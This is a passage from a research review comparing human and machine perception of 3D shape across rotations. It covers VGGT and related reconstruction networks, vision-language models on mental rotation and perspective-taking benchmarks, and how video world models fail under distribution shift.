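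The method works because a second view of the same surface helps determine its depth. If the second picture shows something else, VGGT can use only the depth cues in the first, so it should predict larger errors and output lower confidence.

Bonnen and colleagues rescaled the scores so that guessing gives 0% and a perfect score is 100%. Across 21 conditions, VGGT averaged 83.0%, people 78.9%, and DINOv2-Large 28.5%. DINOv2-Large supplies VGGT's starting features. In a three-way choice, these scores correspond to about 89%, 86% and 52% correct. The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant, and their scores were close on both everyday and abstract objects.

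The abstract objects, such as greebles, are better evidence than the everyday ones because VGGT's training is unlikely to have included anything much like them. VGGT has no special knowledge of objects built into its design, but it was trained on many everyday objects seen from all sides, so it could do well on chairs partly by relying on stored views.

The comparison with DINOv2 was not quite even, because VGGT processed two pictures together, whereas the researchers ran DINOv2 on each picture separately and compared the resulting features. DINOv2 matches individual points well after small turns, so comparing the pictures point by point might have raised its score. Bonnen and colleagues also tested three other models trained on multiple views, DUSt3R, its successor MASt3R and Pi3, but only VGGT reached human accuracy, so multi-view training wasn't enough by itself.

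### Errors and response times

The researchers also checked whether the trials that are hard for VGGT are hard for people. For each trial, they subtracted the average confidence of the two pairs containing the odd picture from the confidence of the remaining pair. In the example above, this margin is 0.55. They sorted the trials into 30 groups by margin. People were right on 63.0% of trials in the lowest group and 92.5% in the highest, and the correlation between margin and human accuracy across groups was 0.83.

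People tended to take longer on trials where VGGT needed more of its 24 multi-view layers to reach the right answer. The layer counted for each trial was the earliest at which comparing the pictures' features gave the right answer, provided every later layer gave it too. This layer's correlation with response time was 0.80, and each extra layer went with about 31 milliseconds more. Average response times ranged from 3.2 seconds in the fastest group of trials to 4.2 seconds in the slowest.

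These correlations are high partly because they compare group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual trials. With VGGT's confidence controlled for, the correlation between layer and response time was only 0.159, which corresponds to about 2.5% of the remaining variation in response times. The 0.159 correlation must come from individual trials, since one that weak across so few groups would be far from significant.

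Bonnen and colleagues acknowledge that the timing may match because the same trials are hard for both people and the network, not because both use the same method. People move their eyes back and forth between the pictures, while VGGT processes all the pictures in one pass. Almost any method of comparing two pictures would need more work for similar objects seen from very different angles. A better test would compare trials that people find equally hard but that VGGT solves at different layers. If response times still differed, shared difficulty would be a weaker explanation.

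### Can two views fit together without a 3D model?

A system can check whether two pictures fit together without working out the object's shape. A point in the scene and the centres of the two cameras define a plane, which cuts the second image along a line. The point's position in the first picture determines this line, and the point must appear somewhere on it in the second. This rule is called the epipolar constraint. For two cameras side by side and facing the same way, the lines are horizontal, so a point must appear at the same height in both pictures. Its depth determines how far along the line it appears.

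If $\mathbf{x}_1$ and $\mathbf{x}_2$ are the point's image positions, each with a 1 added as a third coordinate, the constraint is

$$\mathbf{x}_2^{\top}\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{x}_1 = 0.$$

The fundamental matrix, $\mathbf{F}$, is a 3 × 3 table of numbers that depends only on the two cameras, not on the object's shape or the point's depth. Eight matched points are generally enough to calculate $\mathbf{F}$, and each further match can be used to test whether the two pictures could show the same rigid scene.

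Two pictures can pass this test without showing the same object. When a distant paperclip turns about its vertical axis, each bend stays at the same height, so a different clip whose bends have the same heights but other depths would pass too. A third picture can reveal the mismatch. In the linear-combination example, a point appears at 1 cm, then at 1.866 cm after a 30-degree turn and at 2.232 cm after 60 degrees. If the third picture instead showed the point at 1.366 cm, but at the right height, it would be compatible with either of the other pictures alone, but no rigid clip could produce all three.

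Bonnen and colleagues' method scores only pairs of pictures, so VGGT's result on MOCHI doesn't show that it builds a shape from several views. VGGT's confidence may well reflect more than the epipolar constraint, since shading and outlines also give clues to depth. Clips like the one above would make a stricter test if VGGT received all three pictures at once, because a system that only checked pairs would accept the false clip.

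### What the layers compute

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, looked for the epipolar constraint inside DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3. They trained small probes to predict the fundamental matrix from each layer's features, and measured the error as roughly the distance in pixels between a point and the line it should lie on.

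In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the probes' error in recovering the fundamental matrix dropped sharply around layers 12 to 14 and kept falling afterwards. In DUSt3R, the matrix was already recoverable in the first layers that combine the two views. The smallest singular value of the probes' matrices was also close to zero, as it is for every true fundamental matrix, although the training didn't enforce this. The same probe did poorly on VGGT's early layers, so it wasn't computing the geometry by itself.

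The probes' success in late layers is not very surprising, because VGGT learns to output camera positions and a short formula gives the fundamental matrix for two cameras. The probes are most useful for showing where the network combines the two views.

In *Understanding Multi-View Transformers*, Gaubil, Starý and colleagues (2025) used probes to turn the network's features into 3D points, one patch at a time, so the probe itself couldn't relate one view to another. The shape of the first view was largely in place before the network combined the images. Over several layers, the second view's surface then moved through space, almost as a rigid piece, until it lined up with the first. Attention between images accounted for about 70% of the reduction in disagreement between matching points, while attention within each image mostly improved the second view's shape.

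This is close to the alignment Ullman proposed, except that the network fits two partial surfaces together instead of fitting a stored model to an image. It is also evidence that the network links the depth in one view to the depth in another.

In DUSt3R, easy pairs settled within the first few layers, and hard pairs took many more. DUSt3R is less accurate than people on MOCHI, so needing more layers for harder pairs isn't a sign that a model sees shape as people do. This is another reason to suspect that VGGT matches human response times because the same pairs are hard for both the model and people.

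### Matching heads and what happens without them

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which assign their weights independently. Bratulić and colleagues checked whether each head gave a patch's highest weight to the patch in the other picture that showed the same physical point. Many heads in VGGT's layers 10 to 16 did this, just before the layers where the fundamental matrix became easy to recover. The early layers did not distinguish between similar parts, and matched one chair leg with a different leg, for example. El Banani and colleagues found the same mistake when they tested Stable Diffusion's features.

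Gaubil and colleagues measured how often the best head in each model picked the right patch in three sets of pictures:

| | Indoor scenes | Scanned household objects | Detailed 3D copies of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 89.8% | 70.3% | 55.1% |
| VGGT | 37.7% | 59.3% | 47.0% |
| Depth Anything 3 | 40.2% | 52.2% | 42.8% |

DUSt3R matches best by a wide margin in indoor scenes, but VGGT did better on MOCHI. Accurate matching by a single head therefore can't explain why VGGT perceives shape as well as people do, although VGGT may spread the matching over many heads.

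To test whether the models use these matches, Bratulić and colleagues switched off selected heads by setting their attention weights to zero, then measured how much worse the models' camera predictions became. This avoids the problem with Sanghavi's depth experiment, which measured only the effect on a probe. Switching off four matching heads in one of VGGT's middle layers made the predicted geometry much worse, while switching off heads in randomly chosen early or late layers had little effect. Depth Anything 3 gave a similar result. In DUSt3R, the early layers mattered most, and switching off whole heads often produced impossible camera positions.

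The researchers also tried blocking only the weights between exactly matching patches. This did less damage, because neighbouring patches still carried some of the information. They add that the heads may do more than matching. A stricter comparison would switch off the same number of non-matching heads in the same middle layers, since any disruption to those layers might hurt performance. Still, the experiment is the best evidence so far that a network uses correspondence between views to work out geometry.

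But VGGT doesn't rely only on what it can match. Bratulić and colleagues used pairs of pictures taken 10 to 25 degrees apart and covered patches of one picture with white squares. About half of the heads that had matched a patch before it was covered still gave their highest weight to the correct location. The predicted geometry got only slightly worse, while the results of an older matching method (SIFT) and a learned one (SuperGlue) got clearly worse. The researchers suggest that VGGT fills in what is missing, perhaps because part of DINOv2's training was to reconstruct hidden patches. After such small turns, though, the surrounding matches would also be enough to show roughly where the hidden patch belongs, so VGGT could be using geometry instead.

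A second test separated the two more clearly. The researchers arranged identical symmetrical objects, such as bottles, in a circle. VGGT could work out the camera positions if the lighting cast shadows that distinguished one side from another. When the lighting was symmetrical too, VGGT and the other methods failed because the pictures didn't contain enough information to determine the positions.

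### Geometry from pictures that don't fit together

Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026), in *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, gave these models inputs that provide no good evidence of a single scene seen from several sides. Their benchmark, SysCON3D, includes pictures drawn at random from nine different places, one picture repeated several times, and random noise. VGGT, DUSt3R, MASt3R and the similar model Fast3R produced dense 3D points for all of them. From noise, VGGT produced an umbrella-shaped canopy, with much the same shape whatever the noise.

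The researchers then counted how often a model placed two pictures from different scenes so that they overlapped. In the random mixtures, VGGT overlapped 41% of these pairs and DUSt3R overlapped 70%. With noise, VGGT treated every pair as overlapping.

Classical reconstruction software fails more visibly. COLMAP, the standard program, finds distinctive points, matches them between pictures, discards matches that violate the epipolar constraint, and leaves out any picture it can't place. When the pictures don't fit together, it produces little or nothing. Paul and colleagues turned these failures into a score and used it to rank eight programs that generate new views of a scene. On one set of scenes, the ranking correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from human judgments of 3D consistency. MEt3R, a score based on a learned reconstruction model, reached only 0.24. COLMAP also fails on blank walls,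 shiny surfaces and pictures with little overlap, so a failure doesn't prove the pictures are inconsistent.

VGGT's output and its confidence behave quite differently on such inputs. Paul and colleagues report these average confidences:

| Input | VGGT | MASt3R | DUSt3R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of one real scene | 2.12 | 3.38 | 2.61 |
| One picture, repeated | 2.39 | 3.25 | 3.29 |
| One real scene with patches of noise | 1.73 | 2.10 | 1.87 |
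| Random mixture of scenes | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.34 |
| Pure noise | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.91 |

DUSt3R's confidence is higher for noise than for a real scene. Paul and colleagues conclude that confidence is an unreliable warning, which is fair for learned models in general. But low confidence is a useful warning for VGGT, which still outputs a surface for mixtures and noise but with confidence almost at its minimum of 1. The main exception is the repeated picture.

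That exception is partly a matter of definition. Several copies of one photograph are consistent with a real scene and a camera that never moved. They add no evidence about depth, so they shouldn't score well on multi-view consistency. But VGGT can estimate depth from a single picture, so its confidence needn't be lower when the pictures are copies.

VGGT's internal features also separate pictures of a scene from unrelated ones. Han, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers*, mixed 30 pictures of a scene with 10, 30 or 50 from other scenes. In VGGT's early layers, patches gave similar weight to pictures from their own scene and from other scenes. The difference in weight grew with depth and was largest in the final layer, although VGGT had never trained on mixed sets. VGGT still reconstructed every picture, and the unrelated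 ones damaged the result. Han and colleagues fixed this by discarding pictures that scored below a threshold and running VGGT again on the rest.

### How both results can hold

VGGT outputs a depth for every pixel, or about 270,000 points per image whatever the image shows, so a dense surface isn't a sign that the images contained evidence for one. It also can't exclude an image, and it wasn't trained to, because all the images in each training step came from a single scene. The closest it can come is to output low confidence, which reduces the training penalty for an error.

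Bonnen and colleagues' odd-one-out test uses this signal. One of the three pictures always shows a different object, so VGGT only has to be more confident about the matching pair than about the other two pairs, even if its confidence in those is too high to rule out a match. A network can therefore do as well as people on the test and still build a surface from noise. The test would be harder if all three pictures sometimes showed different objects, because the network would also need a confidence threshold to decide whether any pair matched.

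The knockout experiments fit this explanation too. They used real pairs of views, and the predicted geometry depended on the heads that found the true matches between them. In noise there is nothing to match, so the output has to come from what VGGT learned about typical scenes, which would explain why the canopy barely changes from one noise picture to the next. Unlike analysis by synthesis and COLMAP, VGGT has no separate step that compares the proposed shape with the pictures and rejects it if the fit is poor.

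A strict built-in check that rejected every pair of photographs without matching points could prevent correct reconstructions. Wang and colleagues count it as a success that VGGT correctly reconstructed a scene from two photographs that don't overlap. The epipolar constraint can't help there, because no point appears in both pictures, so VGGT must have relied on what it had learned about how such scenes usually continue.

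Paul and colleagues tried Han and colleagues' filter on their own benchmark. The filter worked well when many of the pictures came from other scenes, and the resulting score was always worse for these mixtures than for real scenes. But the filter failed completely on noise, which it scored as more consistent than real photographs. The late layers seem to detect when a photograph shows a different place, which helped on MOCHI, but not when a set of pictures shows no place at all.

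## Can vision-language models match scenes and objects across rotations?

VGGT can relate one picture to another because it was trained with correct depths and camera positions. Vision-language models such as GPT and Gemini also accept several pictures at once, but they answer in words. If one of them fails to match a scene across a rotation, it may have gone wrong in judging the pictures, in working out how the scene would look from the new side, or in picking an answer after doing both correctly.

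### The Four Mountains test

Doctors use the Four Mountains Test to measure memory for places. A person studies a computer-generated landscape with four peaks, then has to pick it out from four pictures taken from a new direction, with different colours and textures. Scores fall with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region needed for navigation, and in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease.

*4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts the test for models. Its program generated 100 landscapes and rendered each from eight directions. Some versions mark the landscape with objects that differ in shape, colour or both, and others show only bare peaks. The wrong options contain the same objects in a different arrangement, so recognising an object isn't enough to choose the right one.

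A model sees the study picture and four options, all taken after the camera has turned by 0, 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees. The lighting changes even when the camera doesn't move, so the model can't simply compare pixels. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. Frey reports the unrotated trials separately because a model that can't identify the landscape from the original direction would fail the rotated trials for reasons unrelated to rotation.

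The test also measures how different the wrong landscapes are, in metres. If $\mathbf{p}_k$ and $\mathbf{q}_k$ are the positions of the four peaks in two landscapes, the distance between the landscapes is

$$D = \min_{\phi}\;\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left\|R(\phi)\,\mathbf{p}_k-\mathbf{q}_k\right\|,$$

where $R(\phi)$ turns the first landscape by an angle $\phi$. This is how far the peaks miss each other, on average, after the best possible rotation. If two landscapes differ only in one peak that has moved 20 m, $D$ is at most 5 m. In the main set of questions, the nearest wrong landscape was typically 6.8 m from the right one.

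Each model answered the same 100 questions, 20 at each angle. The table gives the percentage correct.

| | No turn | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human observer | 100 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 75 | 82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 35 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 45 | 39 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 19 |
| All 16 models | 61 | 32 | 21 | 15 | 23 | 23 |

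GPT-5.6 Luna recognised every landscape when the camera stayed still, but did little better than guessing when the camera moved. The human row comes from one person, which is enough to show that the pictures contain the answer but not what people typically score.

Larger models did better only on the unrotated trials. As Qwen2.5-VL grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, its unrotated score rose from 30% to 75%, while its rotated score went from 29% to 20%. None of the fourteen open-weight models, with 1 to 235 billion parameters, scored above 31% on rotated trials. The version of Qwen3-VL-235B that reasons at length before answering got the same 19% as the ordinary one. Frey also gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B six instructions, including ones to imagine the landscape from directly above and to rotate the peaks mentally. Its scores ranged from 14% to 24%.

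### Why 135 degrees is the worst angle

Random guessing would get 25% right at every angle. At 135 degrees the models got 15% right (48 of 320 answers), so something seems to have biased them toward the wrong pictures.

The models may choose the option that looks most like the study picture. If the peaks are scattered evenly around the centre, the correlation between their horizontal positions before and after a turn of $\theta$ is $\cos\theta$, which is 0.71 at 45 degrees, 0 at 90 and −0.71 at 135. A model that chooses by resemblance should therefore score above chance at 45 degrees, near chance at 90 and below chance at 135. The pooled scores of 32%, 21% and 15% fit this well.

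If the models relied on resemblance alone, they would score worst at 180 degrees, where the correlation is −1. But they recovered to 23% there, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each got 9 of 20 right. Frey suggests that models may also match the options against a reflection of the study picture, which works for a view from directly behind. However, a model that tried the reflection every time would do as well at 135 degrees as at 45. For Frey's explanation to work, models would have to notice the reflection only when the reversal is nearly exact.

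The dip is less certain than you would expect from 320 answers, because all 16 models answered the same 20 questions and tended to fail on the same ones. A few questions with a tempting wrong option could have caused much of the dip.

### Whether the models hold a coarse map

Frey then replaced the wrong landscapes with more distant ones, typically 31.4 m from the right one, without changing anything else. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rotated score rose from 39% to 85%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31% to 55%. The open-weight models that Frey retested did not improve significantly. Frey concludes that the best models have a map of the landscape but that it is too coarse. Gemini could not have gained 46 points without some information about the layout, but with a person's precision it would not have needed the wrong landscapes to be about 30 m away.

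The first half of this argument is convincing for Gemini, which must have extracted some information about the layout that doesn't change with rotation. But that information could be a list of facts that are true from every side, such as "two peaks close together, one far away", rather than a map. Like a blurred map, such a list would distinguish very different landscapes but not similar ones. It resembles Biederman's descriptions of parts and their relations more than it does a 3D model.

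Including the mirror image of the correct landscape as a wrong option would be a good way to test whether a model uses a map or only a list of distances. The mirror image has the same distances but reverses the clockwise order of the peaks, so a model could rule it out with a map but not with a list of distances.

A blurred map also can't explain a score below chance, because losing information can only bring accuracy down to 25%. If the dip at 135 degrees is real, the models must sometimes rely on resemblance between pictures. It would help to know how accuracy varies with angle when the wrong landscapes are distant. Gemini's score should be about the same at every angle if it uses a coarse map, but should still dip if it uses resemblance.

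Frey also found that the models' errors were spread almost evenly over the nearest, middle and farthest wrong landscapes (30%, 37% and 33%), while the human observer chose the nearest in 10 of 14 errors. The models may be ignoring layout, but a coarse map would also produce an even spread, because all the wrong landscapes in the main set are close to the right one.

The two best models seem to fail at different points. GPT-5.6 Luna told similar landscapes apart perfectly when the viewing direction stayed the same, so it loses precision during the rotation. Gemini missed 7 of 20 even without a rotation, so part of its difficulty comes before that step.

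### Seeing from someone else's position

Other tests measure whether models can work out what a person in the picture would see. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on images of a room from above, with a figure standing in it and a symbol such as a 6 on the floor. A figure facing the opposite way from the viewer would see the 6 as a 9. The figure can face in any direction, but all the rotations are within the image plane, so the task requires no reasoning about depth.

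The smallest model, GPT-4o-mini, mostly answered from its own viewpoint. It named the symbol correctly 82% of the time when the figure faced within 45 degrees of the viewer's direction, and 7% of the time when the figure faced nearly the opposite way. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 45% on the smallest turns, 28% and 32% on the middle ones, and 57% on the largest. In a harder version with two symbols in the room, the model had to name the one on the figure's left or right. The accuracy of o3 fell from 77% on the smallest turns to 27% between 90 and 135 degrees, and was only 31% on larger turns.

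Prunty and colleagues think that the reasoning models use shortcuts that work for opposite views, such as swapping left and right or turning a 6 into a 9. These resemble the mirror rule Frey suggests. Someone who mentally rotated the scene a little at a time would find the middle angles easier than the largest one.

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested only half turns, but on 103 models. Its benchmark, FlipSet, shows a card with characters such as "81" and a toy monkey opposite the camera. Models choose between what the monkey sees, what the camera sees, and two other strings. They chose the camera's view 75.9% of the time and the monkey's view, the correct answer, 9.0% of the time.

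However, FlipSet's answer key has a problem. It rotates the characters 180 degrees, so "d" becomes "p", which is right for a card lying flat between the two viewers. But the card stands upright, and the monkey faces its back. The monkey would see blank paper or, if the paper were thin enough, a mirror image, in which "d" becomes "b". One model reasoned that a "q" would look like a "p" from the other side, which is correct for a see-through card, but the benchmark marked this as an error.

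The 9.0% is therefore hard to interpret. The preference for the camera's view is more robust, because repeating the front of the card is wrong for both a flat card and a see-through one. However, a model that expected blank paper had no correct option to choose.

### Seeing, turning or answering

Several benchmarks include controls that separate the possible causes of failure. On FlipSet, Wang and colleagues gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same pictures. In 90.4% of cases, the models recognised that the monkey's view differs from the camera's. When asked only to rotate the characters, they scored 26.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They scored 10.3% on the task that required both.

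Wang and colleagues conclude that models have both abilities but can't combine them. On average, though, the models had almost no ability to rotate characters, so there was little to combine. The stronger models are better evidence for this conclusion. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100% and 50.5% on the two simpler tasks but only 33.9% on the full one. Part of this drop could come from the answer key, since a model that can rotate characters might reasonably give the mirror image for an upright card.

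Prunty and colleagues wrote out one of their tasks as text to test whether poor vision causes the models' errors. In the task, a "director" stands behind a shelf and asks for an item, but can't see into some compartments because they are closed at the back. When a hidden item fitted the request better than the intended one, o3's accuracy fell from 97% to 37%. Models did better overall with the text version but struggled in the same conditions, so poor vision can't be the only cause. However, the task mainly tests whether a model keeps track of what the director can see, and only the requests involving left and right require a rotation.

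In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) make the most thorough attempt to locate the failure. Each picture shows a pattern of blue dots and the same pattern in red after a shift, a change of size or a rotation in the plane. The model must work out, for example, which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue. The pictures contain no familiar objects, so memorized views don't help. Four open models scored 47 to 52%, close to chance. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4) scored 77 to 83%, and people mostly scored 84 to 94%.

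The researchers then looked inside the open models:

- Linear probes on the vision component's features recovered the direction 83 to 85% of the time.
- Probes on the language component still recovered it 80 to 86% of the time at the last layer, just before the answer.
- With the dots' coordinates given as text, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on direction for dots along a line rose from 41% to 85%.
- Further training of the middle language layers alone repaired most of the failure, while the vision features hardly changed.

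For shifts and changes of size, the open models therefore encode the information they need but fail to use it in their answers. The vision probes recovered shifts and changes of size almost perfectly (97 to 100%) but identified the direction of a rotation only 57 to 78% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was still at chance on rotation after 1,000 training examples of rotation alone, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 54%.

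The text control is also less informative here. Given both lists of coordinates, Qwen2.5-VL-32B rose from 56% to 96% at judging whether two rotated patterns were aligned, but it could do this by checking whether the numbers match, without rotating anything. *Sophon* shows that open models have trouble putting some spatial information into words, but for rotation the information may be weak from the start. People found rotation hard too. Their estimates of the angle correlated with the true one at 0.69 on a circular grid and only 0.20 on a square one.

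### How the form of the answer changes the result

In *Spatial-IQ*, Rim, Long and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on pictures of stacked boxes and cans. The mental rotation task asked how many of the objects visible in one view would be hidden after a turn of 90 or 180 degrees. People did poorly when they had to give a number but were nearly perfect when they chose among five pictures.

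| | Number, 90° | Number, 180° | Five options, 90° | Five options, 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.4% | 45.8% | 96.5% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.1% | 36.4% | 41.7% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.8% | 35.1% | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 35.1% | 31.7% | 22.3% | 20.7% |

At 90 degrees, Claude is only 6 points behind people when the answer is a number, but 55 points behind when the answer is one of five options, where guessing gives 20%. People evidently see which objects disappear but miscount them. The models' scores on numerical answers may also be inflated. A small open model that got 2.1% right when counting whole stacks got 25.7% right here, probably because a few small numbers are often correct.

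Rim and colleagues tried to rule out poor vision by giving every object its own colour, but only when models counted the whole stack, not for rotation. Counting improved by only about 7 points, from roughly 15% to 22% for Claude and Gemini, so models can have trouble with these structures even when the objects are easy to tell apart.

### Linking two photographs

Matching real scenes across a rotation also requires knowing which objects in two photographs are the same. *OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models count the distinct objects across two photographs of one scene. If the first shows four chairs, the second shows three, and two chairs appear in both, the answer is five. A model that just takes the larger count would get four.

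When both photographs showed the same objects, the larger count was always right, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 81.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 70.0%. When each photograph showed something the other didn't, their scores fell to 50.0% and 38.5%. Even then, the answers of four open models for the pair matched the larger of their separate counts 34 to 62% of the time, and matched the sum of those counts at most 18% of the time. One would expect these results from a model that processes each picture well but can't reliably link the two.

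In a second task, the researchers inserted an object into one of two photographs and asked the models whether both could still show the same scene. The answer was yes if the object was somewhere the other camera couldn't see. All twelve models scored between 47% and 56%, where guessing gives 50%. VGGT at least becomes less confident when its pictures come from different scenes.

Models did much better when they had to say which of two objects was closer to a third. GPT-5.5 scored 92.7%. But Qwen3-VL-32B scored 85.3% on these questions with the pictures and 63.7% without them, so part of the high score comes from patterns in where objects usually stand. The photographs were also only 10 to 25 frames apart in the original video, which makes this an easier test of rotation than Frey's landscapes.

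### Reasoning, tools and generated pictures

Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, argue that models fail because they can't work through a picture step by step as people do. They showed people and four models pairs of flat, letter-like shapes that were either the same or mirror images. As the angle between the shapes grew, people took longer to respond and the models made more errors. For angles up to 90 degrees, the correlation between people's response times and the models' accuracy was −0.88.

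If the researchers are right, models should improve when they can do the steps some other way. Reasoning in words doesn't seem to be enough, since it didn't help Qwen3-VL with landscapes or the open models that Suhas and colleagues tested on counting. On the eight visual puzzles in *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026), people scored 80% and the best models scored below 50%. Structured instructions made models worse at the mental rotation and paper folding puzzles there.

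Tools work better, at least on flat shapes. When o3 could run a program to crop and rotate pictures, it only had to compare the results, and it was nearly perfect on Budny and colleagues' rotation task. The same tool would not help with a turn in depth, which would require a program that first recovers the 3D layout. Frey describes one such system, by Ruan and colleagues, which uses reconstruction software to build a top-down map of landmarks. A text-only model that reads this map does almost as well as one that sees the pictures.

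Models that generate images could in principle draw the rotated scene and then look at it. Rim and colleagues tested three image-editing models by having them colour the objects that answer each question. On mental rotation, the best of them, Qwen-Image-Edit, was right about 31% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image about 27%. The models had to mark objects in the existing picture, so the test doesn't show whether drawing the scene from the new side would help.

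Companies have released stronger models since most of these tests, so scores may have risen. The most informative comparison would be to run Frey's rotated trials twice on one of the newer models, once with only the pictures and once with reconstruction software.

### A network built to rotate

Khazoum and colleagues' network, which reached 96% on new block figures turned in depth, has a built-in rotation step. Its first stage converts each picture into a 3D grid of numbers, and its second stage converts each grid into a list of steps from cube to cube. The third stage compares the two lists and outputs "same", "mirror image", or a turn of 90 degrees either way or of 180 degrees. If it outputs a turn, the network rotates the second picture's grid by moving each number to its new position and interpolating, then produces a new list from the rotated grid and compares again. It stops after six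 turns.

A figure 120 degrees away typically needs one 90-degree turn, which leaves the two figures close enough to have the same list. On average, the network made no turns when the figures were aligned, 0.71 when they were 60 degrees apart, and 1.03 when they were 120 or 180 degrees apart. These averages match the number of turns people made with the thumbstick fairly well. The network doesn't explain why people take longer at 180 degrees than at 120, and its errors didn't fall on the same trials as people's.

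The network did not need the turns. Khazoum and colleagues trained a version of the third stage to answer "same" or "mirror image" directly from the two lists, and it scored 97%. Turning helped only when they cut the third stage down to a single layer, which scored 96% with turns and 86% without. So most of the network's advantage over ordinary ones comes from the first two stages, which recover the figure's 3D layout and describe it in a way that keeps handedness. A vision-language model with a good enough description of the layout might also not need to rotate anything step by step.

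The network learned the descriptions with a lot of supervision, from 201,600 examples that the researchers had labelled with the right list of steps. Frey's landscapes would be a natural next test for the network's first stage because they turn only about the vertical axis, like the block figures in its test. If the grid holds the layout, accuracy should stay about the same for rotations from 45 to 180 degrees and depend only on how far away the wrong landscapes are.

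## Predicting how learned world models fail under new conditions

A system that holds the layout of one of Frey's landscapes should be able to draw it from another side as well as pick it out of four pictures. Drawing the next view is what a learned world model does. It is a network that predicts how a scene will look or change, given what a camera has recorded and what someone does next. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) writes the core of one such model, Genie, as

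$$z_{t+1} = F(z_t, a_t),$$

where $z_t$ is a compressed code for the scene at one moment, $a_t$ is an action, and $F$ is a function that the network learns from video. Nobody writes laws of motion into $F$. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a higher bar, and defines a physical world model as one that simulates the world according to its physical laws.

A distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and use, takes a different form for each kind of world model. A video generator continues a clip from its opening frames or a written description, so a new condition might be a ball that rolls more slowly than any in its training clips. An interactive simulator redraws the scene as a user steers a camera or a car, and the shift is a camera position that no recording covers. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *M⁴World* that driving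 simulators built only from recorded drives get worse when the car leaves the recorded path, and they trained a generator to invent what is missing. A robot can use a world model to predict the result of each action before choosing one, and the shift may be a moved camera or a cup where none stood during training.

### What each account predicts

Suppose a simulator learned from videos in which the camera circles objects at eye level. If the simulator works from stored views, accuracy stays high however far the camera circles, because every view along that path is familiar. If the camera instead rises by 45 degrees, the nearest stored view is 45 degrees away, and a unit with the 40-degree bell curve from the earlier example responds at only 53% of full strength. Errors should therefore jump when the camera moves off the eye-level circle covered in training.

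If a network builds a 3D model, its accuracy should be the same in both directions until the camera reaches surfaces it has never recorded. Symmetry sets another limit, as it did for VGGT with the evenly lit bottles. Symmetry should matter less for an interactive simulator, which can add up the user's camera commands to track the camera's position.

A model that has learned geometry and strong priors about typical scenes should be accurate across viewing angles. Its errors should depend on how unusual the scene is, and it should produce detailed output even when its input shows no coherent scene, as VGGT did when given noise.

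### Generators that copy similar training cases

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on up to 3 million simulated clips of flat coloured balls that roll, collide or fall. They then gave each generator the first three frames of a new clip, which are enough to work out the ball's speed, and measured the speed in the frames it generated. For rolling balls with speeds and sizes inside the training range, the largest model trained on the most data had an average error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the same measurement gives for the true clips. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. Neither bigger models nor a hundred times more data reliably reduced this error.

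When the training clips contained only slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0), a ball that started at a middle speed tended to drift towards one of the two trained ranges. When the gap was narrower, the generators got most middle speeds right. In collisions, they handled untrained combinations of speeds that lay among trained ones, and made large errors outside the region the trained combinations covered. Siddiqui and colleagues' networks showed much the same pattern with paperclips, but for angle instead of speed.

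A video generator trained on balls rolling right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 sped up slower balls. When the training also included mirrored clips, a slow ball sometimes turned round after the opening frames and rolled left. Kang and colleagues suggest that the generator followed the mirrored clips because they were the closest match. But if closeness is measured by velocity, a ball rolling right at 1.0 is 1.5 from the slowest trained ball rolling right and 3.5 from the slowest one rolling left, so a generator that always followed the nearest case would never reverse it. A generator that picked stored cases at random, favouring close ones, would sometimes reverse it. Weighting these two cases by a bell curve of width 2, chosen only for illustration, gives a reversal about 22% of the time.

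How close a new condition is to the training data also depends on which properties the model weighs most. Kang and colleagues trained a video generator on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames showing a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the object changed into the shape that had been paired with its colour in training. Across several experiments of this kind, colour mattered most, then size, then speed, then shape. The opening frames showed the shape clearly, so a generator that treated shape as a lasting property would have had no reason to change it. The shapes were flat, though, so the experiment didn't test how a generator handles depth.

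In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested the nearest-case idea against the rival idea that a generator falls back on one default, such as Earth's gravity. They gave three public generators a first frame and a written request, for example for gravity like the Moon's, then tracked the falling object and calculated the gravity that would produce its path. This method recovers the right value almost exactly on simulator clips. On the generators' clips, the recovered gravity hardly changed with the request. The slope of recovered against requested gravity was between −0.03 and 0.07 for all three generators, whereas it would be 1 if the two rose in step.

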